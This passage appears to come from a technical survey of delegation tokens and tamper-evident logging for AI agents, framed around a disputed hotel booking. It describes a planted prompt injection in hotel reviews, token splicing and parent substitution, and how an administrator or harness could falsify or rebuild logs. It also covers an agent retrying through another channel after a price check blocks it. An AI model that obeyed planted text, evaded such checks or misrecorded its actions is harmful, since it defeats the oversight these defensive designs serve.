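These rules compare one token with another and limit each action separately, so they don't cap total spending. The booking agent could place three orders of 400 euros, each within its authority, and the hotel's check would pass all three. The trip agent could also give 400 euros of authority to each of four booking agents, for a total of 1,600 euros, more than it had itself. Asor leaves such branching to the systems that issue tokens. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on accumulated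 actions among the field's main unsolved problems. To make 400 euros a total budget, somebody has to keep a running total that every seller checks.

### Who can check the limits offline?

Attenuation is older than AI agents. Macaroons, a token design from 2014, let a holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer. The issuer seals the token with a keyed hash, which is computed from both the data and a secret. A holder can add "up to 400 euros" and compute a new seal from the old one, but can't reverse the computation to remove the restriction. But a verifier needs the original secret to check the final seal. A hotel with that secret could check Alice's macaroon offline, and could also create new ones in her employer's name. This makes macaroons unsuitable for a hotel that the employer has never dealt with, though the risk is tolerable among one company's services.

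Biscuit, a later token format, replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The hotel needs only the issuer's public key, which lets it check tokens but not create them. Asor objects that Biscuit's format isn't an IETF standard and that it includes an engine for Datalog, a logic-based query language. Those choices may deter a hotel whose software already reads OAuth tokens, but anyone with the public key can still verify a Biscuit offline.

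Asor's own design uses public-key signatures in the familiar OAuth format. The hotel receives the whole chain of tokens and needs only the public key that verifies the first one. It can check the links, limits and expiry times without contacting anyone else. Asor works for a company, Attenu, and publishes a software library alongside the draft, so Asor has a stake in the comparison with rivals.

An offline check can miss a cancellation. If the hotel downloads the list of revoked tokens at nine and Alice withdraws her permission at noon, the hotel may still accept the token at one. Asor recommends tokens that last seconds or minutes for the final steps of a task. Liu and colleagues instead have agents return to the authorisation server for every handoff. The server can then check the current state and ask Alice a question, but no agent can delegate anything while the server is down.

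### Within one company and across several

Once the hotel has accepted the reservation, its front desk software has to call other internal systems to hold a room and charge a card. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) describes tokens that carry the user's identity, the calling software's identity and the context of the authorisation through a chain of calls within one trusted domain. The hotel's payment system could then link a charge to Alice's reservation. Without the tokens, it might be able to trace the charge only to the front desk. The context is meant to stay unchanged throughout the chain, so the tokens don't reduce authority at each step. They also don't cover work passed to another company.

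The sample token above depends on the hotel trusting the employer's authorisation server. Identity chaining is for cases where each company trusts only its own server. Alice's agent asks the employer's server for a signed grant addressed to the travel company's server and gives it to the booking agent. The booking agent exchanges the grant for a token that works in the travel company's systems, and the process can repeat at the hotel. The servers still need to know and trust each other's keys. The IETF invited final comments on the specification by 11 May 2026, and a revised draft followed in July. The specification doesn't define how the servers should represent the information they carry across, and Liu and colleagues hope to use their chain of records for this.

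Their draft is inconsistent about who signs the earlier records, which would matter in Alice's dispute. One passage says each record keeps the signature of the server that issued it, while another says the receiving server signs the earlier records again as they cross the boundary. If the travel company's server re-signs the employer's record, the hotel has the travel company's assurance about what the employer authorised, even though the travel company is one of the suspects. The trip agent's own signature would help here, if someone had included it.

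### Splicing

In delegation-chain splicing, someone joins pieces from separate delegations into a sequence that never took place. For example, they might present Alice's genuine subject token with the genuine actor token of an agent that has never worked for her. If the authorisation server checks only that each token is valid, it may issue a new token that identifies that agent as acting for Alice.

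Chiradeep, a contributor to the IETF's OAuth mailing list, proposed in February 2026 that servers compare the two tokens. Alice's token should name the agent meant to use it, and that name should match the agent in the actor token. The "may_act" field would separately show that Alice, or the server on her behalf, had authorised that agent.

A simple name comparison fails if Alice's token is addressed to "booking agent" and the actor token comes from "copy 31", so the server needs a record of which copies belong to which service. Another participant, Dissanayaka, pointed out that an agent often discovers its helpers as it works. The trip agent can't list a booking company in "may_act" before it has searched for one. She was considering a consent step at each handoff instead, which adds a delay.

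Lombardo, a security architect at Amazon Web Services, doubted that a single rule could suit every server and wanted the operator to judge the risk. He also noted that a recorded chain reveals past dealings. Chiradeep conceded that a vulnerability he had cited as a real example had different causes (unsigned tokens and a missing check on the customer's account). The discussion therefore identified a plausible weakness but no confirmed attack. By then he was mostly asking that the standards name the risk, because implementers were unlikely to look for it otherwise.

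Offline chains need their own protection against substituted parent tokens. A dishonest agent might present a valid 400-euro token with someone else's 5,000-euro token as that token's parent, to make a wider grant look legitimate. In Asor's design, each child token contains a hash of its parent's exact contents. The substituted parent produces a different hash, so the hotel rejects the chain.

Each token can specify the public key of the agent entitled to use it, so that a thief who copies the token can't use it without the matching private key.

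The hash shows which parent a child token refers to, but not that the parent's holder agreed to create the child. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides that evidence by having each agent sign the next token with the key its own token is bound to. Asor requires a valid signature on every token, but specifies whose key must verify the signature only for the first token. If anyone could sign the later tokens, an outsider who had seen the trip agent's token could create a child token for their own agent. This looks like an omission that a revision could fix, and it matters because the hotel relies entirely on those signatures to trust an offline chain.

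### A signature from Alice

None of these chains requires Alice herself to sign anything. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a 2025 paper by South and co-authors, proposes a framework that starts with the user. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the log-in standard built on it, with three linked tokens. One identifies Alice, one describes the agent, and a delegation token states that she authorises the agent within certain limits. A hotel that received all three could connect the order to an identified person and see what she had allowed, and the tokens could withhold personal details the hotel didn't need.

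South and co-authors also address how agents interpret Alice's one-sentence request, which the token drafts mostly leave aside. They propose translating the sentence into structured permissions that people can inspect. An error in that translation would carry through every later step. If the trip agent had understood her to want four nights at 340 euros, it could have passed on authority for 1,360 euros, correctly narrowed from 1,500. Every signature would verify, and the chain would accurately record the misunderstood request. The best chance of catching such an error is to have Alice approve a readable summary before the first handoff.

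Payment companies have started to use this kind of signed consent for purchases. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partner organisations. As announced, the protocol uses signed documents called mandates to record what a buyer has authorised. When Alice is present, the seller signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and she signs it too. When she will be away, she signs an intent mandate beforehand with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. A separate payment mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

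If Alice had signed an intent mandate for two nights at no more than 200 euros each, anyone with that mandate and the hotel's four-night cart could see that they conflict. The hotel's signature on the cart would show what it had offered to sell. If Alice had instead been present and signed the four-night cart without reading it, the same evidence would count against her. A mandate covers the agreement to buy, so a dispute about whether the hotel provided the room needs other records.

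### When hostile text borrows good authority

Suppose every control described so far is in place. The booking agent is authorized to book two nights in Lisbon for up to 400 euros. It opens a page of hotel reviews where someone has planted a sentence telling AI agents to reserve a particular non-refundable room at 200 euros a night. The agent complies. The order is for the right city and dates and costs exactly 400 euros, and the hotel finds nothing wrong with the chain.

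Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes prompt injection as a version of this problem, in which text from an untrusted source causes an agent to use the authority of the human at the top of the chain. Asor notes that with attenuation, an injected instruction can't make a child exceed its parent's authority, so Alice can lose at most 400 euros on one order. Within that limit, the attacker can still spend her money as freely as she could.

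The same review suggests keeping two maps of a task, one showing who passed authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and where it went. A website can appear on both, as a service the agent has permission to use and as a source of text that nobody should treat as an instruction. Under this proposal, the software that approves each tool call would consult both maps to check whether the content behind the action was entitled to prompt it. The review describes enforcement at that moment as another of the field's main unresolved gaps.

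Delegation tokens record only who authorized which agent to do what. Alice's investigator could use them to identify copy 31 and the permission it held, but would also need to know what the agent had read before it placed the order to determine whether the planted sentence decided its choice of room.

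## What must a record of an agent's actions contain, and how is tampering detected?

The travel company's log might contain this entry for Alice's hotel:

```
time        14:02:07
agent       booking agent, copy 31
action      reserve a hotel room
arguments   Lisbon, from 10 March, 4 nights, 340 euros a night
result      confirmed
```

An investigator can compare this entry with Alice's limit of 200 euros a night, but couldn't if it said only "reservation sent, 14:02". The entry doesn't show which web pages copy 31 had read, who passed it the task, or whether anyone approved the order. The entry is also stored in an ordinary database, where an administrator could change the 4 to a 2.

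### Five dimensions and one log entry

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions and give each one two metrics.

| Dimension | First metric | Second metric |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Action coverage rate: the share of relevant actions that appear in the record | Record fidelity: the share of the necessary fields that the record preserves, averaged over the recorded actions |
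| Lifecycle coverage | Lifecycle phase coverage: the share of the run's phases that the record shows | Gap burden: the total length of the missing phases, in steps or in time |
| Policy checkability | Structural policy decidability rate: the share of machine-checkable rules that the record can settle | Audit detection latency: the time from a violation to the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Attribution completeness: the share of relevant actions with a full chain back to the person who started them | Attribution chain depth: the average number of links recovered |
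| Evidence integrity | Integrity strength: a four-level scale | Verification cost: the time it takes to check the whole record |

**Action recoverability.** Suppose copy 31 accepted the handoff, searched for rooms, read a page of reviews and made the reservation. If the log leaves out the reviews, it covers three of the four relevant actions, so its coverage is 75%. An investigator needs five fields to reconstruct the reservation: the hotel's name, the arrival date, the number of nights, the price and the result. The entry above lacks the hotel's name, so its fidelity is 80%. An entry that read "Reservation sent, 14:02" would count as full coverage of the reservation but contain none of the five fields.

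**Lifecycle coverage.** Copy 31 may have first tried to order the room through one channel, been blocked by a price check, and then sent the order through another. The entry would look the same if the first attempt had succeeded. Phase coverage falls by the same amount whether a missing phase had one step or a thousand, but gap burden distinguishes the two cases. Neither metric helps an investigator determine whether a retry absent from the log never happened or wasn't recorded. Nian and colleagues suggest that software could mark the start and end of every phase, but they consider this an open problem.

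**Policy checkability.** Suppose three rules apply: no more than two nights, no more than 200 euros a night, and a manager's approval for any order above 1,000 euros. The entry contains enough information to check the first two rules but not the third, so the decidability rate is two-thirds. The detection latency for the price violation is close to zero because it could be detected from the log at 14:02. Alice found the charge a week later, but detection latency measures only how soon the record makes detection possible.

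**Responsibility attribution.** The chain runs from copy 31 through the trip agent to Alice, but the entry names only copy 31, so the entry's chain depth is one out of three. The entry adds nothing to attribution completeness, which counts only full chains.

The fifth dimension, evidence integrity, applies to the log as a whole. The travel company's ordinary database gets the lowest of the four levels, because someone could have edited any entry in it.

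Nian and colleagues call a run auditable if it meets the deployer's thresholds on seven of the ten metrics. The other three (detection latency, chain depth and verification cost) only describe how convenient the audit will be. The paper gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds, and Nian and colleagues have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system. Someone could use the framework to find gaps in the travel company's log but would have to decide for themselves whether 80% fidelity is good enough.

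### The approval nobody recorded

The employer's rule about orders above 1,000 euros illustrates the paper's main formal result, that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules undecidable. Let F be the set of fields needed to decide whether an agent followed a rule. If any field in F is missing from every entry that could bear on the rule, the verdict is "undecidable", because a decision needs all of F.

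Alice's hotel cost 1,360 euros, so it needed a manager's approval. If the log's format has no field for approvals, the log will be the same whether a manager approved the order at 14:01 or nobody approved it. Examining the log therefore can't show which happened.

Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result. The paper's definition of an undecidable verdict is also slightly too strict. Suppose a single rule requires both a price below 200 euros and a manager's approval. The price of 340 euros shows that copy 31 broke the rule, but the verdict still counts as undecidable because the approval field is missing. An auditor can avoid this by splitting the rule in two.

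A field for approvals is only a partial fix. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which a firm promises that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails a document to a journalist after someone clicks "confirm" in a chat window. The agent's log contains the confirmation, but the firm's authorisation server has no record of a permission covering that recipient and that attachment, so the email violates the firm's written policy.

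Similarly, a "yes" in Alice's chat history would show only that someone using her account had confirmed something. An approval that named the hotel, the four nights and the price would be much better evidence, especially if it came from the authorisation server rather than the agent. It still wouldn't show that she understood what she was approving. Zhao also points out that AIMS, an IETF draft on agent identity, requires logs to include the requested action but not its arguments. A log could therefore meet the draft's minimum and still leave out the number of nights.

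### Chaining the entries together

Suppose the log now contains everything an investigator needs. A hash chain can show whether someone has changed it since. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i-1))

Here e_i is the content of entry i, H is the hash formula, and h_0 is a fixed starting value. The travel company's log might look like this, with invented four-character hashes instead of the usual 64-character ones.

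| Entry | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Received handoff: 2 nights, at most 200 euros | h_1 = H(e_1, h_0) = 5c1e |
| 2 | Reserved 4 nights at 340 euros | h_2 = H(e_2, h_1) = a907 |
| 3 | Hotel confirmed | h_3 = H(e_3, h_2) = 41bd |

An administrator changes the second entry to "Reserved 2 nights at 200 euros". When an investigator recomputes that entry's hash, the result is d3f2, which doesn't match the a907 in the log. If the administrator has also replaced a907 with d3f2, the second entry passes but the third fails, because its logged hash, 41bd, depended on a907 and recomputing it with d3f2 gives 08c6.

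Anyone who controls every row of the log, such as its administrator, can alter an entry and use a short program to rebuild the hash chain from that entry onwards, however long the log is. The whole log then passes verification.

The rebuilt log ends in the hash 08c6, so it would fail a check against 41bd if Alice's employer had received that hash that afternoon. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's log on a separate machine and includes a function that returns the latest hash, so that the operator can store it elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that without such a copy, nobody could detect a complete rewrite by a privileged user.

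Signing the latest hash also stops an administrator who doesn't have the signing key from rebuilding the log undetected. It doesn't stop the travel company, which has the key and can sign the rebuilt log. But if someone outside the company has kept the earlier signature, the two signatures show that the company signed two different histories, which would be hard to explain.

A stored hash protects only the entries that came before it. If the company sends out a hash every midnight, it has almost ten hours to rewrite the entry for Alice's hotel before the next hash covers it.

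### One entry among a million

Suppose the company has sent out the latest hash of its log, and the hotel wants proof that the reservation is in that log. With a hash chain, the company would have to provide every entry from the reservation onwards, most of which concern other customers. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs.

Suppose a log has four entries with hashes a, b, c and d. The company computes one hash from a and b, another from c and d, and a final hash, the root, from those two. To prove that the second entry is in the log, the company gives the hotel the entry, the hash a, and the combined hash of c and d. The hotel computes b from the entry, combines a and b into one hash, combines that with the hash of c and d, and checks that the result matches the published root.

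That proof takes two hashes for four entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a million entries (about 2^20) need about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The hotel sees none of the other customers' entries. The company can use a similar proof to show that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, meaning that nobody has removed or rewritten the earlier entries. Certificate Transparency, the public record of certificates issued to websites, uses the same structure.

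### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Level | Protection | If someone changes "4 nights" to "2 nights" |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | An ordinary file or database table | The change leaves no trace |
| 1: append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them | There is no cryptographic check that would reveal the change |
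| 2: hash-chained | Each entry's hash depends on the one before | The chain breaks, unless someone rebuilds it |
| 3: signed | Outsiders can check signatures without relying on the original system | Rebuilding the log also requires the signing key |

Only two of the surveyed approaches offered any protection of this kind. A company can't add it later by signing an old log after a dispute begins, because someone may have edited the log before it was signed.

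A log's level on the scale doesn't depend on who holds the signing key, so a travel company that signs its own log reaches the top level even when it is the party under suspicion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that others must still trust an operator that runs an append-only log on its own systems.

### What Aegis blocked and recorded

Aegis is a program that sits between an agent's model and its tools. It scans the text of each tool call for signs of risk, applies the deployer's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It writes each decision to a signed, hash-chained log. Nian and colleagues use Aegis as evidence that good records are practical, along with a scan of open-source projects and a method for working out which agent wrote which part of a text.

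They report that Aegis supports 14 agent frameworks and blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set before they took effect. It wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Alice wouldn't notice this, since a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

Two of the paper's authors, Yuan and Zhao, also built Aegis. They and their coauthors acknowledge that all the paper's evidence comes from their own tools, and they call for independent replication. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample of real ones, a perfect score would be compatible with Aegis missing about 6% of real attacks.

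The delay is the more convincing result because it doesn't depend on the choice of attacks. But Aegis fully records only the agent that made the call and that agent's session. It records only part of the chain behind them, so its entry for the hotel might identify copy 31 without showing that the trip agent passed on the task or that Alice asked for it.

### Agent Flight Recorder

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose a fuller entry with eight fields.

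| Field | In Alice's case |
|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed reserving four nights at 340 euros |
| Policy evaluation | Which rules the software checked, in which version, and the result |
| Human approval | Who approved the order, when, and what the screen showed them |
| Execution | The exact request that went to the hotel |
| Effects | The hotel's confirmation |
| Context provenance | The pages copy 31 had read, each with a hash of its content |
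| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and its tools |
| Delegation provenance | The trip agent, the matching entry in its log, and the authority it passed on |

With separate fields for intent and execution, an investigator could see whether ordinary software had changed the order after the model proposed it. The context field would show that copy 31 had read the page of hotel reviews with the planted sentence. The investigator would also need a saved version of the page to find the sentence, because a hash can confirm the page's content but not reproduce it. The context field wouldn't prove that the sentence had influenced the choice of room.

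"Intent" here means the tool call that the model proposed, so the record lacks the original task or instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, which uses a similar term for that task or instruction, recommends recording it too. Otherwise the investigator can't compare the order with what Alice asked for. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) adds, from its review of earlier work, that software should write each entry as the event happens, not reconstruct it after the task is finished.

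The recorder links entries in a hash chain and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It combines each tree's root with the previous batch's result and publishes the new result on a blockchain, a public ledger that the travel company can't rewrite. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries.

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle trees | With published results |
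|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different histories to different people | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain alone missed edits and deletions only in the last entry, because no entry followed it to reveal the change. A real attacker would probably choose recent entries more often than one time in ten, so the 90% is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate for real attacks. The final row needs published results because each version of the log is consistent on its own.

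Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. Publishing the results for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event a second, the company could rewrite at most about the last 100 seconds without contradicting a published result.

These measurements come mostly from synthetic workloads, with a check on 38 events from real coding agents. They suggest cost isn't much of an obstacle, but they don't show that anyone needs a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues didn't test the alternatives, and accept that a shared log or timestamping service may be cheaper when the parties have agreed on one beforehand.

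### Right to History

Alice might instead run an agent on her own laptop, where no company keeps a log. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own hardware. Zhang's program, PunkGo, runs separately from the agent. Agents submit their actions to PunkGo, which checks their permissions and budget before adding the actions to a Merkle tree.

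Zhang sets out five properties that the program should always have:

- nobody can change or remove past entries through the program;
- every action that passes the checks gets an entry;
- the root always matches the log;
- agents can't act outside their permissions;
- agents can't overspend their budgets.

In one test, Zhang bypassed the program and changed the third of five entries directly in the database, and the altered entry no longer matched the root. The other four properties also passed their tests, although the supporting proofs are sketches that no software has checked. A typical action took less than 1.3 milliseconds, and a proof for a log of 10,000 entries needed 14 hashes, or 448 bytes.

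PunkGo's log is less complete than the paper's title suggests, because it omits actions that PunkGo rejects. If an agent tried five times to book a 5,000-euro suite and then booked something within its budget, the log would contain only the last booking. Zhang argues that making attempts costly deters this kind of probing, but an investigator would still want to know about the rejected attempts.

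Zhang also excludes attackers with full control of the computer, who could stop the program and rebuild the tree. Alice has that control over her own laptop. The log could help her find out what her agent did, but the hotel would have little reason to believe it unless she had regularly sent the tree's root to someone else.

### An intact log can still be wrong

A valid signature doesn't prove that an entry is true. PunkGo, for example, records what an agent claims to have done and doesn't check whether it happened. None of these techniques can show that every action has an entry, either. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly leave completeness out of their goals.

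Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Hearsay* whether a hash chain detects false records written by a harness, the software that calls tools for a model and usually also writes the log. They added a hash chain to a coding agent called aider and made its harness falsify the log. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs, so it detected none of these changes.

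This also happens without anyone interfering. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three together, the harness rejects the reply, requests a single call and leaves the whole exchange out of its record. It lost replies for this or a similar reason in 19 of 28 runs. Overall, Dai and colleagues found 33 misleading records among 365 that they had not altered, nearly all from SWE-agent.

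Careful reading doesn't reliably detect tampering. When Dai and colleagues made small changes to 115 records, one AI model flagged 49% of the altered versions and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered versions, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, caught 37% of the altered versions.

Zhao argues that an agent's own log can't prove its compliance. If two histories differ only in one forbidden action that the agent left out of its log, the log is the same in both, so no method that reads only the log can tell whether the agent followed the rules. Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature covers only the entries that exist.

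### Putting the recorder outside the agent's reach

Tampering is easier to detect with a second record that neither the agent nor the people running it can edit. Dai and colleagues kept their own ledger of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of the processes the harness started. By comparing this ledger with the harness's records, they caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They set the comparison rules before the records existed, which makes the result more credible. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that outsiders can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

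The travel company could get a second record by sending every reservation through a gateway that a different team runs. The gateway would log the hotel, the number of nights and the price as each reservation went out. The company would also have to block every other route to the hotel, because the gateway can't record reservations that bypass it.

Separating the recorder from the agent also protects the log from an attacker who takes over the agent. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has called for logs that agent systems can't tamper with. But if the same administrator controls both the agent and the gateway, the second record adds little.

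Alice's investigator already has a second record, because the hotel keeps its own copy of the order. Auditors check each record against the other. An order that appears only in the company's log may never have happened, and the log may be incomplete if an order appears only in the hotel's records.

A mismatch between records doesn't necessarily show who caused it. In Zhao's email example, the agent's log contains three emails and the mail gateway's log contains four. The agent may have sent the fourth without recording it, its log may have lost the entry, or a person may have sent it from the same account. Zhao withholds a verdict on that email until another record shows who sent it.

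Proving that an agent broke a rule is usually easier than proving that it always followed one. One well-documented order for 340 euros a night is enough to show that the booking agent exceeded Alice's limit. To show that the agent never exceeded any customer's limit, the travel company would need evidence that its records include every order.

### Tool calls and stated reasons

Copy 31's log might also contain an explanation, such as "I chose this hotel because it is close to the conference". This is weaker evidence than the reservation, which the investigator can compare with the hotel's records and the charge on Alice's card. No outside record shows why the model chose the hotel. The model wrote the explanation itself, and the explanation might sound just as reasonable if the planted sentence had determined the choice.

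Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action that the model proposed but none of its reasoning, because reasoning text varies between models and versions, may contain private information, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to keep it.

Readers tend to trust an agent's own words too much. Dai and colleagues asked three AI models to investigate runs and cite their evidence. The models overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their citations supported by something other than the agent's own words. The harness had invented a sentence in 14 of the runs, and one model quoted that sentence as the agent's own report in all 14.

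The record of a tool call can also be false if it comes only from the harness. In the same study, only 16 to 22% of the models' citations pointed to material from outside the harness. An explanation can still be a useful lead. If copy 31 had written that a review recommended the room, the investigator would know to look for a saved copy of that review.

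## How does the chain of custody survive a handoff between organisations?

Alice's hotel order passed through three companies, and each logged only its own part. To connect the parts, an investigator needs a chain of custody, a practice borrowed from forensic work.

When a police officer seizes a phone, she seals it in a numbered bag and writes down what it is and where and when she found it. Everyone who takes the bag afterwards signs for it, with the date and the reason. An examiner then copies the phone's storage, works on the copy, and records the copy's hash so others can check that the copy hasn't changed.

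Suppose nobody signed for the bag between Monday evening and Wednesday morning. The phone may be untouched, but someone could have swapped it or deleted messages. The signatures from Wednesday onwards can't rule that out, because they vouch only for whatever arrived on Wednesday. If the examiner had recorded a hash on Monday, a matching copy on Wednesday would show that the data had survived the gap. (How a court treats such a gap is a legal question.)

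Alice's order has gaps of this kind. The employer's log shows an outgoing request for two nights, but the travel company's log shows an incoming request for four. After the booking, an employee of the travel company pastes the confirmation into an email to Alice. The email includes the hotel, dates and price, but lacks copy 31's identifier, the signature on its message and any link to a log entry. Nobody can tell from the email which agent produced the text or whether the employee changed it.

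### What a credential leaves out

In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) consider companies that pass work to each other without a shared authority, a public log or a plan agreed in advance. They find that credentials leave two gaps in the evidence.

One gap concerns outputs, because a token that permits a hotel reservation doesn't cover the confirmation that the agent writes afterwards. The other concerns the path the work took, because the booking agent's record may name the trip agent as the source of the work without proving that Alice's employer agreed to the handoff.

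In Liu and Yu's design, the deployer's runtime (the software that runs the agent) signs each output to close the first gap. The agent doesn't hold the signing key or fill in the signed fields.

1. The booking agent writes a confirmation.
2. The travel company's runtime computes the confirmation's hash.
3. The runtime creates a record containing the hash, the company's name, the agent's instance, an expiry time, a number that it uses only once, and a reference to the parent record, the one from which the work came.
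4. The runtime signs the record and releases it with the confirmation.

The recipient finds the company's public key in a list of admitted companies, checks the signature and expiry time, and recomputes the hash from the bytes it received. If it keeps a record of the single-use numbers it has seen, it can also reject a replayed record.

Alice could show which company had released the confirmation if she had the original file and its record. The pasted email might fail the check even if the employee changed nothing, because the hash depends on every byte and a mail program can alter line breaks or quotation marks. The employee would therefore have to forward the file and the record together.

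The prototype has no session or sequence numbers, so it can't show which of two outputs came first or whether someone moved an output from one session to another.

### Who has to sign the handoff?

Liu and Yu compare three ways to record the path. In a signed linked list, each record contains the hash of its parent, and the company that creates the record signs it. In the Merkle-chain variant, each record contains the Merkle root of all the records so far. A Merkle tree allows short proofs, but they bring no benefit here because Liu and Yu's verifier checks the whole chain.

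Both designs are vulnerable to a stolen signing key. Suppose an intruder steals the travel company's key, writes a record of a 5,000-euro booking, gives a genuine record from Alice's employer as its parent, and signs it with the stolen key. The hashes and signatures all verify, so the employer appears to have delegated a booking it knew nothing about.

In the third design, a co-signed graph, both companies sign the link between their records. They sign the same text, which includes the hash of the parent record and nearly every field of the new one. An intruder who has only the travel company's key can't produce the employer's signature.

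Liu and Yu state this result as a game. The attacker holds the receiving company's key, may collect genuine signatures from other companies, and wins if the verifier accepts a link that the parent company never signed. The attacker wins with probability 1 against the linked list or the Merkle variant. The attacker would have to forge a signature or break the hash to win against the co-signed graph, so the probability is negligible if the signature scheme and the hash are sound.

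| Whose key the attacker has | The attacker's aim | Linked list or Merkle variant | Co-signed graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The travel company's | Claim that the employer delegated a booking | Succeeds | Fails |
| The employer's | Change the employer's record after the travel company has linked to it | Fails | Fails |
| The travel company's | Rewrite the later records of its own agents | Succeeds | Succeeds |
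| Both companies' | Invent a handoff between them | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The text that both companies sign includes the hash of the booking agent's output, so the employer can sign only after the agent has produced that output. By then the hotel may have accepted a non-refundable order. The countersignature is therefore evidence of the handoff but comes too late to serve as approval for the purchase. The handoff fails if the employer's signing service rejects the request or doesn't respond.

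### 27,000 false histories

To test the designs, Liu and Yu generated five kinds of false history:

- a record with no genuine parent;
- a chain with a middle record cut out;
- a record moved from one chain to another;
- an old record changed after others had linked to it;
- a parent with more children than its limit allows.

Liu and Yu ran each kind of attack 1,000 times against each design, then repeated the first four with the checks on outputs and signatures included. The verifier rejected all 27,000 attacks. Because they chose the attacks themselves, they present this only as evidence that their software follows its own rules.

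Signatures alone aren't enough to protect the chain of custody. If each company signs only its own identity, someone can remove a company from the middle of the chain and the remaining signatures will still verify. To prevent this, each record includes a hash of its parent record. Each record also includes the number of records there should be, because someone could present only part of the chain.

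Checking the path in chains five levels deep took an average of 24 microseconds for the linked list, 73 for the Merkle variant and 499 for the co-signed graph. Liu and Yu also ran a complete task on one laptop, using separate programs for the parent, the child agent and a tool server, and a local language model to write the output.

| Evidence | Average time for the whole task | Size of the evidence | A claim forged with only the child's key |
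|---|---|---|---|
| None | 771 ms | 0 bytes | Nobody can check it |
| Linked list | 826 ms | 1,868 bytes | Accepted |
| Co-signed graph | 813 ms | 2,096 bytes | Rejected |

The linked list does less work than the co-signed graph, so its slower average is probably noise from a sample of 30 tasks per row. The model took most of the time. In another test, on Amazon servers in three zones, all 1,000 valid co-signed chains passed. Issuing the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 5.0.

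The computing overhead looks small, although the cloud measurements exclude encrypted connections and key-management services. Liu and Yu also controlled every party in their tests. A real employer and travel company would have to agree on a format, exchange keys and keep their signing services running, and nobody has measured how much work that takes.

The signature shows only that the travel company's runtime released certain bytes. It would be just as valid if a planted review had steered copy 31, or if an intruder who controlled the runtime had made it sign something the agent never wrote. The design also depends on whoever admits companies to the list of keys, because an impostor on the list would look like any other company.

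### A notary for signed statements

Two companies can agree to sign a false history, so an outside witness is sometimes useful. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust) is an IETF framework for recording signed statements with such a witness. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues designed it for supply chains, where a statement might describe a software release (*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*).

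In Alice's case, the travel company could sign a statement that its booking agent had received a request with a particular hash. It would send the statement to a transparency service, which another organisation could run. The service would check the statement against its own policy, add it to an append-only log and return a receipt. The company could then give both to an investigator.

The IETF compares registration to notarisation. A notary can confirm that someone signed a document without knowing whether its contents are true, and a receipt likewise doesn't show that a statement is true. Each SCITT statement has a single issuer, so a statement from the travel company doesn't show that the employer agreed with it. A receipt also doesn't show that the company registered everything it should have.

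The SCITT architecture became RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard, in June 2026. The specification for communicating with a transparency service has been approved and is being edited for publication. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 related documents, more than a dozen of them about AI agents. These proposals compete, so two companies could both use SCITT and still be unable to read each other's agent records.

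### The auditing draft

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a problem much like Alice's. A user asks for a cheap flight. The request passes through a booking agency's agent and an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. The user might be owed a refund but can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake.

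Their architecture asks the user's software, the agents and the outside services each to record their own part, using four types of record.

| Record | What it covers | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, replies, approvals and conversations between agents | Alice's request for a hotel |
| Delegation | Who passed authority to whom, and within what limits | The trip agent gives the booking agent a 400-euro limit |
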